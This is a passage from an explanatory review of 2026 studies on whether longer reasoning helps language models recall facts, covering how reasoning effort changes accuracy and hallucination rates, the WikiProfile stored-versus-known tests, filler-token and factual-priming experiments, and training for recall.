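A more serious limitation is that the theorem treats all the information in the weights as available, however hard it is to extract. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) illustrates this with a long row of zeros that contains a single 1. The row fully determines where the 1 is, but a procedure that can inspect only 10 of 1,000 positions will find it 1% of the time, while one that can inspect them all will always find it. Inspecting more positions makes a correct answer more likely without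 adding any information to the row.

Language models hold facts that they fail to use. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates in questions about scientists. It also asked separately for the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. For the Claude-low configuration, about 61% of the wrong choices came on questions where the model got both facts right. Failing on both facts accounted for at most 5.5% of errors. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) both report that thinking can also recover single facts that a model has stored but doesn't produce at once.

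Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish two situations. A question is information-limited if the model has too little information about the answer, so more thinking can't help much. It is compute-limited if the model has the information but hasn't yet extracted or combined it, so more thinking can help. Many questions are partly both, since they require a model to recall something and then reason about it.

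The distinction is sensible but hard to test, because nobody can directly measure how much information a large model's weights contain about a particular fact. The researchers infer which situation applies from whether thinking helped, so almost any result would fit. The theorem rules out only a gain in accuracy on facts that have left no trace in the weights, so it doesn't predict that accuracy on a real benchmark will stay flat.

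### Fourteen models thinking for longer

Between June 2025 and March 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric (the Wikipedia-based test in the FACTS collection), and all 824 from FRAMES, which includes the Pink Floyd question and others that take several steps.

The researchers lengthened the thinking in whatever way each model allowed. They changed the effort setting for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini. They set thinking budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens for the two Gemini 2.5 models and 1,024 to 4,096 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. For five small open models, they used budget forcing, appending "Wait" up to 12 times.

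The researchers instructed most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because, with it, those two declined more than 80% of the questions. Another model graded the answers, and its grades differed from human grades in only 2 of 300 sampled cases.

Longer thinking barely changed accuracy for most models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points from nearly tripling its thinking. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort. For the models that received extra "Wait"s, accuracy rose and fell without a trend.

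Meanwhile, several models gave many more wrong answers when they reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate rose by more than 15 points as its average reasoning trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rate rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5.

Accuracy may stay flat because the missing facts are not in the weights. That may be largely true for SimpleQA, where many questions are obscure. It's a weaker explanation for FACTS Parametric, because the models have probably read the answers in Wikipedia, though they may not have retained them. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It's also possible that a few hundred tokens of thinking already recover most of what a model can recover, so thinking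 longer adds nothing new. Both explanations predict flat accuracy from low effort to high.

### More answers, not worse ones

The rise in hallucinations came mainly from questions that the models had declined to answer at lower effort. Zhao and colleagues looked at the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong at high effort but not at low effort. At low effort, it had declined to answer 95.0% of them. The share was above 85% on the other two tests.

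One of these questions is when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an AI research society. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered several possible years and declined to answer. At high effort, it invented details to support 2005 and gave that as its answer, a pattern the researchers liken to confirmation bias. The correct year is 1993. The model lacked this fact at both settings, and the longer reasoning only led it to give a wrong answer instead of declining.

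A model can become more willing to answer with longer thinking, even when the prompt doesn't mention declining. At low effort, GPT-5 mini got 22.1% of the SimpleQA questions right and 40.6% wrong, and declined the other 37% or so. It declined much less often when it thought for longer.

The researchers don't explain why thinking has this effect. Kalai and colleagues offer one reason why models tend to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. When developers tune a model to do well on such tests, it learns to guess. This doesn't explain why it would guess more after 3,000 tokens than after 300, although a longer trace gives it more opportunities to come up with a candidate answer.

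In two models, longer thinking lowered the hallucination rate instead. Grok-3 mini's rate fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. The 14-billion-parameter distilled R1's rate fell by more than 12 points on SimpleQA, though it still got more questions wrong than some smaller models. Of the SimpleQA questions that each model stopped answering wrongly, Grok-3 mini declined to answer 93.1% and the distilled R1 declined 88.8%. Longer thinking made both models more likely to decline, but, like the other models, neither gained any facts from it.

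Majority voting has a similar effect. Sampling 15 answers per question instead of one cut GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate by 8 points and the distilled R1's by more than 15, while their accuracy hardly changed. When voting removed a wrong answer on SimpleQA, the new response was "I don't know" 74% of the time for GPT-5 mini and 97% for Qwen3-8B. A likely reason is that wrong guesses differ between samples and split the vote, while every "I don't know" counts towards the same total.

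Changing the prompt alone can greatly affect the hallucination rate. When the researchers removed the option to decline to answer from the prompt, Qwen3-8B got more than 90% of SimpleQA questions wrong, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each got more than 70% wrong. Longer thinking still did not consistently improve accuracy.

### When the thinking is too short to finish

The Gemini 2.5 models are the clearest exception to the flat accuracy. Both gained more than six points on SimpleQA as the budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and even more on FRAMES. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens did not improve SimpleQA accuracy further.

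At the smallest budget, the models often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning. One FRAMES question asks who would have been Britain's prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the visible summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking ends after the model works out that she would have been born in 1958, and the model wrongly answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, recalled who was in office then, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. The question was compute-limited because the model had already learned the prime ministers' dates and only needed to finish the arithmetic.

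Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer more often when its thinking was cut short. Its hallucination rate therefore rose with its thinking budget, by more than five points on all three tests, even though it also answered more questions correctly.

### Some thinking against none

All the comparisons so far are between less thinking and more. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues also compared a small amount of thinking with none (almost none for GPT-5) in six models that allow the choice. The table shows SimpleQA results in percent, first without thinking and then with it. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of attempted questions that the model got right.

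| | Right | Wrong | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 45 → 74 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 15 → 35 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 30 → 32 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 38 → 36 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 5 → 10 |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8 → 9 |

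With an average of fewer than 500 reasoning tokens, GPT-5 doubled its accuracy and made fewer mistakes, so greater willingness to answer can't explain the gain. Since it had no access to outside sources, the theorem implies that the information behind the extra correct answers was already in its weights.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain is harder to interpret. It attempted about 70% of the questions with thinking and 42% without, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted was about the same. Some of the additional correct answers may therefore be ones it could have produced without thinking, had it attempted those questions. Claude Sonnet 4 shows a weaker version of the same pattern.

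The two much smaller Qwen models got no more SimpleQA questions right with thinking than without, and mostly became more cautious. On FRAMES, however, thinking roughly doubled their accuracy, from 8.3% to 17.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 8.6% to 18.3% for the larger one. These results fit the theory that thinking helps a model combine facts it has but does not supply obscure facts it lacks.

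The first few hundred tokens of thinking can help a great deal with factual questions, at least in a model that knows a lot, but the next few thousand seem to add little.

### The same model with a search engine

If longer thinking fails because the model lacks information, it should become useful again when the model has a source of information. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of questions that are hard even with a search engine. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, given that a 2023 article discusses the film's allegorical theme and that the article's author shares a name with a winner of a certain architecture medal.

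With a search tool, increasing reasoning effort raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, the model produced nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest effort setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy stayed the same and its hallucination rate rose by more than 10 points.

Search adds a second source to the chain, so the limit becomes the information in the model and the search results together. The data-processing inequality allows this limit to be much higher than the limit for the model alone.

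However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because a model that works longer with a search tool can also run more searches. Part of the gain may come from reading more documents rather than from reasoning more carefully about the same ones. The distinction hardly matters to users, since the extra effort helped either way when the model could look things up.

### Newer models

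The 14 models date from 2025. For the leading models of late 2026, the best evidence comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which has a benchmark of closed-book questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly at its highest effort setting and 67% at the next one down. On the previous version, *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra scored one point lower at extra-high effort than at high effort, on a scale that subtracts points for wrong answers. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% at extra-high effort and 56% at high effort. These models know far more than those in the older study, and the last step up in effort still makes almost no difference. But the comparisons cover only neighbouring settings near the top of the range, where one would expect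 the smallest gains.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, compared low, medium and high reasoning effort. In September and October 2026, they gave models the names of 500 people, places, events and other subjects, and asked for every fact the model knew about each. They then checked a sample of the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, effort made little difference to a score that combines how much of the reference material a model covered with how many of its statements the sources supported.

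Claude Opus 4.6 changed much more. Its coverage of the reference facts rose from 17.2% at low effort to 30.6% at high effort, but the share of its statements that the sources supported fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. The number of subjects for which it produced nothing fell from 90 of 500 to 15, and the number of statements per subject roughly doubled, from 11 to 23. As with the short questions, more effort mainly led the model to assert more, although much of what it added here was true.

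Models can also differ in this way for reasons unrelated to trace length. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines fewer closed-book questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

Thinking can make a model more willing to answer on one test but not on another. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 things that don't exist, with names such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and counted any response other than declining as a hallucination. The model with the 25-point rise on SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b, hallucinated less here at medium effort than at low effort.

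*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, also found fewer wrong answers with more thinking, but for a different reason. The researchers built questions in Arabic and English from 791,060 facts in the Arabic Wikipedia, most of them obscure. They sampled eight answers to each question and counted a fact as known if at least three-quarters were right, and unknown if fewer than a quarter were. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the language and which of the five models was tested.

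The researchers ran gpt-oss-120B at three levels of reasoning effort on a subset of about 150,000 facts. The average reasoning trace grew from 73 tokens to 359, then to 1,420. The share of facts the model knew in Arabic rose from 11.5% to 14.6%, then to 16.1%. In English, it rose from 21.2% to 23.2%, then fell by 0.3 points. Even the small Arabic gain at high effort is probably overstated, because nearly half of the samples at that level ran out of tokens before the thinking ended, and the researchers excluded facts for which most samples were invalid.

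The larger model's hallucination rate in Arabic fell from 80.8% at low effort to 73.6% at high effort, whereas gpt-oss-20b's rate on SimpleQA rose. The larger model declined fewer than 3% of the questions at any setting, so there were few declined questions to turn into wrong answers, and almost every additional correct answer replaced a wrong one. The rise that Zhao and colleagues found depends on a model declining many questions at low effort.

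Aijaz and colleagues also calculated that at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens that models wrote about unknown facts came before a wrong answer. The percentage is so high largely because a fact counts as unknown only if the model nearly always gets it wrong. Their comparison of reasoning length on known and unknown facts is more informative. On the Arabic questions, gpt-oss-120B wrote an average of 412 reasoning tokens about facts it didn't know and 210 about facts it did, while Gemma-4-12B wrote 1,062 and 561. Both models wrote about twice as much on the facts they didn't know, where reasoning was least likely to help.

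## Can thinking recover facts a model holds but cannot reach?

Thinking can recover many facts that a model has stored but can't produce when it answers immediately. Models that think first correctly answer many factual questions they would otherwise get wrong, even when the questions need no step-by-step reasoning. This doesn't break the information limit, because the facts were already in the weights. The two main studies come from overlapping teams at Google Research. One tests separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can produce it, and the other examines why thinking helps.

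### Stored facts and known facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, is named for two reasons a model might get a factual question wrong. It may never have learned the answer, or it may have stored the answer but fail to find it. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these, so the researchers built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and tested each fact in two ways.

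In the first test, the researchers give the model the opening paragraph of an article, cut off just before the fact, and ask it to continue. For example, a paragraph about the Scottish band Love and Money names three members who came from the band Friends Again and breaks off at "along with bassist". The right continuation is Bobby Paterson. Chat models sometimes continue a text in another plausible way, so a second version ends the same passage with a direct question. The model answers each version eight times, and the researchers call the fact encoded if more than half of the answers to either version are right. They turn thinking off so that the model has less chance to work out the answer from other facts.

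The second test removes the passage and uses four ordinary questions. Two ask for the bassist, in different wordings. The other two ask the reverse, which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The researchers count a model as knowing the fact only if most of its answers to all four are right.

A model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but it must pass all four to know the fact. Some facts therefore count as encoded but not known because the model can recall them in only one direction. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the order was reversed, but only about 65% in both directions.

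"Encoded" also describes a model's behaviour, and nobody has located these facts in the weights. The researchers tried to choose facts that are hard to guess, but a hundred words of context still contain clues, so a model may sometimes complete the passage with an informed guess. It may also have stored a fact that neither version of the test elicits.

### Five profiles, thirteen models

Calderon and colleagues ran the four questions with thinking on and off and sorted the facts into five profiles. In direct recall, the model has encoded the fact and answers correctly without thinking. In recall with thinking, it has encoded the fact but answers correctly only when it thinks. In a recall failure, it has encoded the fact but doesn't answer correctly either way. In an encoding failure, it hasn't encoded the fact and doesn't answer correctly. A few facts fall under inference without encoding,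 where the model fails the encoding test but answers correctly after thinking.

The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the 13 models. The Gemma 3 models have no thinking mode, so the researchers told them to reason step by step.

| | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
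| **GPT-5** | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| **Gemma 3 1B** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in WikiProfile. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. Most of their remaining errors are therefore failures to recall facts they had encoded.

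The smallest models more often fail to store a fact than to recall it. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Some of that rise was inevitable, because a model has to store a fact before it can fail to recall it, but the results do mean that adding parameters improved storage faster than recall.

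In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't otherwise know. It recovered far fewer of the facts they hadn't encoded, 5% to 20% according to the paper's text. A figure caption gives 5% to 15%, but the profile percentages for GPT-5 mini work out to about 19%, so the wider range looks right. For the best models, the rate for unencoded facts is based on very little data, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40. GPT-5 mini failed to encode about 360, and thinking recovered a much smaller share of those than of the facts it had encoded but didn't otherwise know, where the rate was about 52%.

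This contrast is the main reason to think these models are recalling stored facts. If thinking mostly produced lucky guesses, it should help about as much with facts the model had never stored. The researchers concede that inference could explain part of the difference, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work out the answer. But they consider recall the simpler explanation, since each question asks for a single fact and requires no chain of deductions.

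The results hold up well against the researchers' choices of threshold and grader. When they required a model to be right more than 99% of the time instead of more than half, the frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts, and more than 10% of facts still needed thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the questions and graded the answers, but a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

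### Facts outside the famous parts of Wikipedia

It's harder to say how far the percentages apply to other facts, because WikiProfile covers the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles, which a large model has very likely read. Aijaz and colleagues tested Gemma-4-12B with thinking on and off on their whole collection of obscure facts from the Arabic Wikipedia. Thinking raised the share of facts the model knew from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. That is a real gain relative to the starting point, but at least three-quarters of the facts remained unknown in each language.

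Aijaz and colleagues argue that the facts they classed as unknown are missing from the models, not just out of reach. Depending on the model, 91% to 98% of these facts appeared in none of eight sampled answers. In three of the models, a simple classifier could also usually distinguish known from unknown facts using the model's internal state before it generated any text.

Neither result shows whether the facts are absent or stored but unreachable. A stored fact that the model can't reach would also be missing from all eight answers, and the internal state might reflect a failed search, whatever the cause. A test like the unfinished paragraph about Love and Money would help distinguish these cases, but the researchers didn't run one. They say the distinction makes no practical difference if nothing gets the model to produce the fact. Many of these facts are probably absent, because the models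 are smaller than GPT-5 and the facts much more obscure.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

On WikiProfile, frontier models encode rare facts nearly as well as popular ones but recall them much less reliably. Calderon and colleagues used page views to roughly estimate how often a fact appears in training text. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

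Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, which cut the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. Similarly, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

A model that has learned that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which band played its first gig there. Researchers call this trouble with reversed questions the reversal curse. When the 13 models tested had four answers to choose from, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the models did better on them. The models could recognize the answer in both directions and had trouble only with producing it. This is evidence against the explanation that models learn the connection in one direction only,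 because reversed questions would then be harder in any format.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, may also weaken a model's ability to recall facts more than its ability to recognize them. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model for a specialist field cut its score on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. This comparison is less direct than the one for reversed questions because the multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA.

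### Right more often, and more reliably

WikiProfile also shows that consistency and accuracy can rise together. If thinking only made answers more varied, a model that had given the same wrong answer to a question eight times out of eight might now give the right one twice. More questions would then have at least one right answer in eight tries, but few would have seven or eight.

For six of the models trained to think, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, thinking increased both the number of questions answered correctly at least once and the number answered correctly on nearly every attempt. When a model can find a stored fact, repeated attempts tend to give the same answer, so it becomes both more accurate and more consistent.

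Prompting Gemma 3 to think step by step didn't have the same effect. The three larger versions answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer correctly nearly every time, as one would expect if the prompt mainly made their answers more varied. GPT-4.1, which also relied on a prompt, improved modestly on both measures. Calderon and colleagues suggest that reliable recall may depend on training a model to think, though the models also differ in size and in many other aspects of their training.

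These measurements count only right answers, so they can't show whether thinking also makes wrong answers more stable. They differ from Tang's results on brainteasers, where thinking barely increased the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in every run. The two findings are compatible because a brainteaser has no stored answer that the model could recall in every run.

The researchers also checked whether rewording a question affected the results. None of 104 comparisons between wordings close to the article and more natural ones showed a significant difference. This is limited evidence that models answer paraphrases consistently, because each comparison used overall success rates. A model could get different questions right under each wording and still have the same success rate.

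### One model, with thinking on and off

Gekhman and colleagues looked more closely at why thinking helps, using three models whose thinking can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference must come from how it uses what it has stored. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a collection built from templates such as "Who is [X] married to?"

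*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that many models still write visible reasoning when thinking is turned off, and do so more when a question allows a wider range of answers. If a model reasons a little with thinking off, comparing the two modes would underestimate how much thinking helps.

Gekhman and colleagues measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model answers a question n times and c of the answers are right, the usual estimate is

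pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n are all wrong. If 5 of 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 42% and pass@100 is 100%. If none are right, every value is zero. The researchers drew 100 answers per question in each mode and averaged over the questions.

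Comparing pass@k with thinking on and off at large k tests whether thinking brings out new answers or only makes likely ones likelier. If it only makes likely answers likelier, the two scores should converge as k grows, because a model that answers at once would eventually produce the same answers. In the experiments, the gap persisted up to 100 samples and often widened. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k. Some correct answers that appeared with thinking on therefore did not appear in 100 attempts with it off.

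A high pass@k is of little use to someone asking a question, though, because they don't know which of the hundred answers is right. Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, also rose with thinking, but often by less than pass@k.

Breaking questions into steps doesn't seem to explain the gains from thinking. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified are single-step, and the researchers found no sign that thinking helped more with the multi-step ones. There were only about a hundred multi-step questions, though, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

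### Thinking with nothing to say

One possible explanation is that a trace helps simply by being long. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results. Extra tokens therefore give the model more computation before it answers, whatever their content. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer.

In one experiment, researchers let Gemini 2.5 Flash write a reasoning trace as usual, then replaced the trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length and had the model answer from that filler. On SimpleQA Verified, the model was right 20.6% of the time with thinking off and 26.2% with the filler. On EntityQuestions, the filler raised accuracy from 45.7% to 55.4%.

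The researchers also tried a trace with a single "Let me think." to check whether being in thinking mode was enough to explain the improvement. It helped less than the repeated version. The two traces differed only in length, so the extra computation must have caused some of the improvement.

In one example, the model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. With thinking off, it answered 2019. With thinking on, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't run, and correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but gave a wrong answer with the single phrase. Guesses about a year can easily differ by one, so this example illustrates the effect but is weak evidence by itself.

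On SimpleQA Verified, filler helped more as it grew to about 2,048 tokens, but its benefit fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. No length of filler matched real thinking on a score that combines all values of k and gives the larger ones more weight, but filler came close on single-answer accuracy. With its real traces, the model was right 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, on slightly smaller sets of questions. Filler therefore seems to have produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy.

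*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found similar effects in open models. When models had to recall two numbers and add them, 50 tokens of counting raised Kimi's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek's from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model uses the extra tokens to work on the question. These tasks mix recall with arithmetic, so the gain could come from better recall or better arithmetic.

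### Related facts as stepping stones

The content of a trace matters too. Traces for simple factual questions rarely contain step-by-step deductions, but they often mention facts related to the subject. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that writing these facts down helps the model recall the answer, much as thinking about a school might help a person remember a classmate's name. They call this factual priming.

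In one experiment, a second model extracted the facts from each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces. Any that repeated the question or identified the answer were removed, and the rest were given to Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off. With this short list, the model recovered most of the pass@k gains from thinking. Meaningless text of the same length helped much less, so the extra computation alone can't account for the result.

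For example, the researchers asked a model to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it incorrectly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off. It again answered Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

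With the first nine kings listed, the model only has to recall who came next, rather than connect the number ten directly to a name. That is closer to how a history of Nepal would present the information, which fits WikiProfile's finding that models recall facts best in contexts like those in which they learned them.

A list might also give the answer away less obviously. The first filter removed a statement only if it linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. When the researchers deleted every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of filler. Priming can backfire when the facts a model writes down are false.

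### When the first token is the obstacle

When a model answers at once, its first token limits what the rest of the answer can be. People can often recall a name after hearing its first sound, and Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent on 16 open models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a study unconnected to Google's experiments. They supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model finish. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three sets of English questions. A random first token lowered accuracy.

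The cue makes guessing easier, since someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. The researchers therefore compared the correct first token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and to which the model gave about the same probability. In four models, the correct token led to a more confident continuation 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models seem to recognize a correct start, but the effect is modest, and some of the corrected errors must be good guesses.

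Sampled reasoning reached many of the same facts. Llama-3.1 8B found the right answer in at least one of 16 step-by-step attempts for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Sok and colleagues treat at least one correct answer in 16 attempts as a sign that a model has encoded the fact, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But it is a different test, because WikiProfile measures encoding with thinking off, and allowing 16 attempts makes it easier to pass by guessing.

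In the Gemma 3 models, a single step-by-step attempt did much worse than the cue. A model can be able to produce the right answer and still give another. The researchers found that models were usually more confident in their own wrong start than in the right one.

### Why thinking longer still adds little

These gains come from turning thinking on rather than extending it, so they need not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that accuracy stayed flat when most models thought for longer. In their tests, GPT-5 also improved greatly when it went from almost no thinking to a little.

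Both findings make sense if a model recovers most of what it can early in the trace. Listing the kings of Nepal takes a few dozen tokens, and another thousand tokens after that add little. Filler stopped helping at around 2,000 tokens, and a short list of facts gave most of the benefit of a full trace.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) gives a clear example. gpt-oss-20b answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly with thinking suppressed and 60.1% with thinking, using traces that averaged just 94 tokens. The same model gave many more wrong answers on SimpleQA when it thought for longer.

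No experiment here tracks how many encoded facts a model recovers as a real reasoning trace grows. Calderon and colleagues tested only two thinking settings, zero and the default, so they can't say when in the trace recovery happens, or whether more thinking would recover the 11% to 12% of facts that frontier models still failed to recall. Filler is also an imperfect stand-in for real thinking, since thousands of repetitions of one phrase may confuse a model in ways that ordinary thinking doesn't.

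A greater willingness to answer may explain some of the extra right answers on SimpleQA, but it can't explain much on WikiProfile. Fewer than 5% of the responses there were neither correct nor incorrect, so the models were already attempting nearly every question.

How much thinking improves a test score also depends on the questions, because it can help only with answers the model has encoded but can't recall without it. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, thinking raised the TriviaQA accuracy of a distilled R1 with 1.5 billion parameters by less than one point, from 11.8% to 12.7%, probably because a model that small has few stored facts to recover.

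### Training models to recall better

Developers mostly train reasoning models on problems such as maths and coding, so the models may never have learned to think in ways that help recall. Ma and Hewitt found weak evidence of this. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt of models that were already thinking raised their scores on factual questions by 0.8 points on average. It slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models on maths problems.

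They then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with much the same method DeepSeek used for R1. The model received full reward for an exact answer and half for a response that contained the answer, with a small penalty for the wrong format. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA** | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| **Natural Questions** | 30.7 | 34.9 |
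| **HotpotQA** | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| **SimpleQA** | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and HotpotQA of questions that combine several facts. The gains there are a better guide to general recall than the ten points on TriviaQA, where the model had practised on thousands of similar questions. The change on SimpleQA is too small to distinguish from chance. That is what one would expect if a 20-billion-parameter model never learned most of those obscure facts. (The paper also reports much larger gains in exact matches, such as 36.5% to 63.6% on TriviaQA, but many of those come from learning to answer with a bare name or phrase.)

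Training on the model's own successful traces, without rewarding new attempts, raised the TriviaQA score only to 63.8%. Training the model to give the right answer without thinking first lowered the score to about 26%.

It's unclear what the model learned to do differently. Its traces on TriviaQA grew only from 94 tokens to 107 on average, and Ma and Hewitt couldn't see a consistent improvement in them. Sometimes the trained model searches for longer. When asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam, it considered Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, then recalled the dam's full name and settled on Mexico. More often it gets to the answer sooner. Before training, it attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to an invented Pakistani writer after several rounds of doubt. After training, it wrote "Rudyard Kipling" straight away.

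Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, tried to make the recalled facts visible. They gave a model a question and up to ten related facts, none of which contained the answer, and trained it to write down the missing facts. A separate model, which was kept unchanged, then answered the question using both sets of facts, and the first model earned a reward when that answer was right. In a second stage, the first model learned to think and then answer the question itself.

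On four sets of questions that it hadn't trained on, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.9% after this training, compared with 29.7% for the untrained model when told to reason step by step. The prompts supplied related facts, so these weren't closed-book questions, and some of the priming came from outside the model. RECITE, a prompting method that has a model write out what it knows before answering, reached 38.2% on the same questions without any training. On the three sets that Ying and colleagues used for training, their model beat RECITE by more, 33.1% to 28.2%.

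## Does training a model to reason make it more or less factual?

Large models trained to reason usually answer more short factual questions correctly than comparable models without that training. The same kind of training often lowers small models' scores, and it has raised the share of unsupported claims in long answers, even in a large model. Reasoning models therefore tend to do better than ordinary models when a study counts right answers, but often not when it counts false statements.

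Any difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 may come from changes made in training as well as from thinking before answering. Researchers can keep the weights the same by switching thinking on and off in one model.

### Three ways to train a reasoning model

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give a model example responses and adjust its weights to make those responses more likely. The model learns to imitate the examples, whether or not it could have worked out their content on its own.

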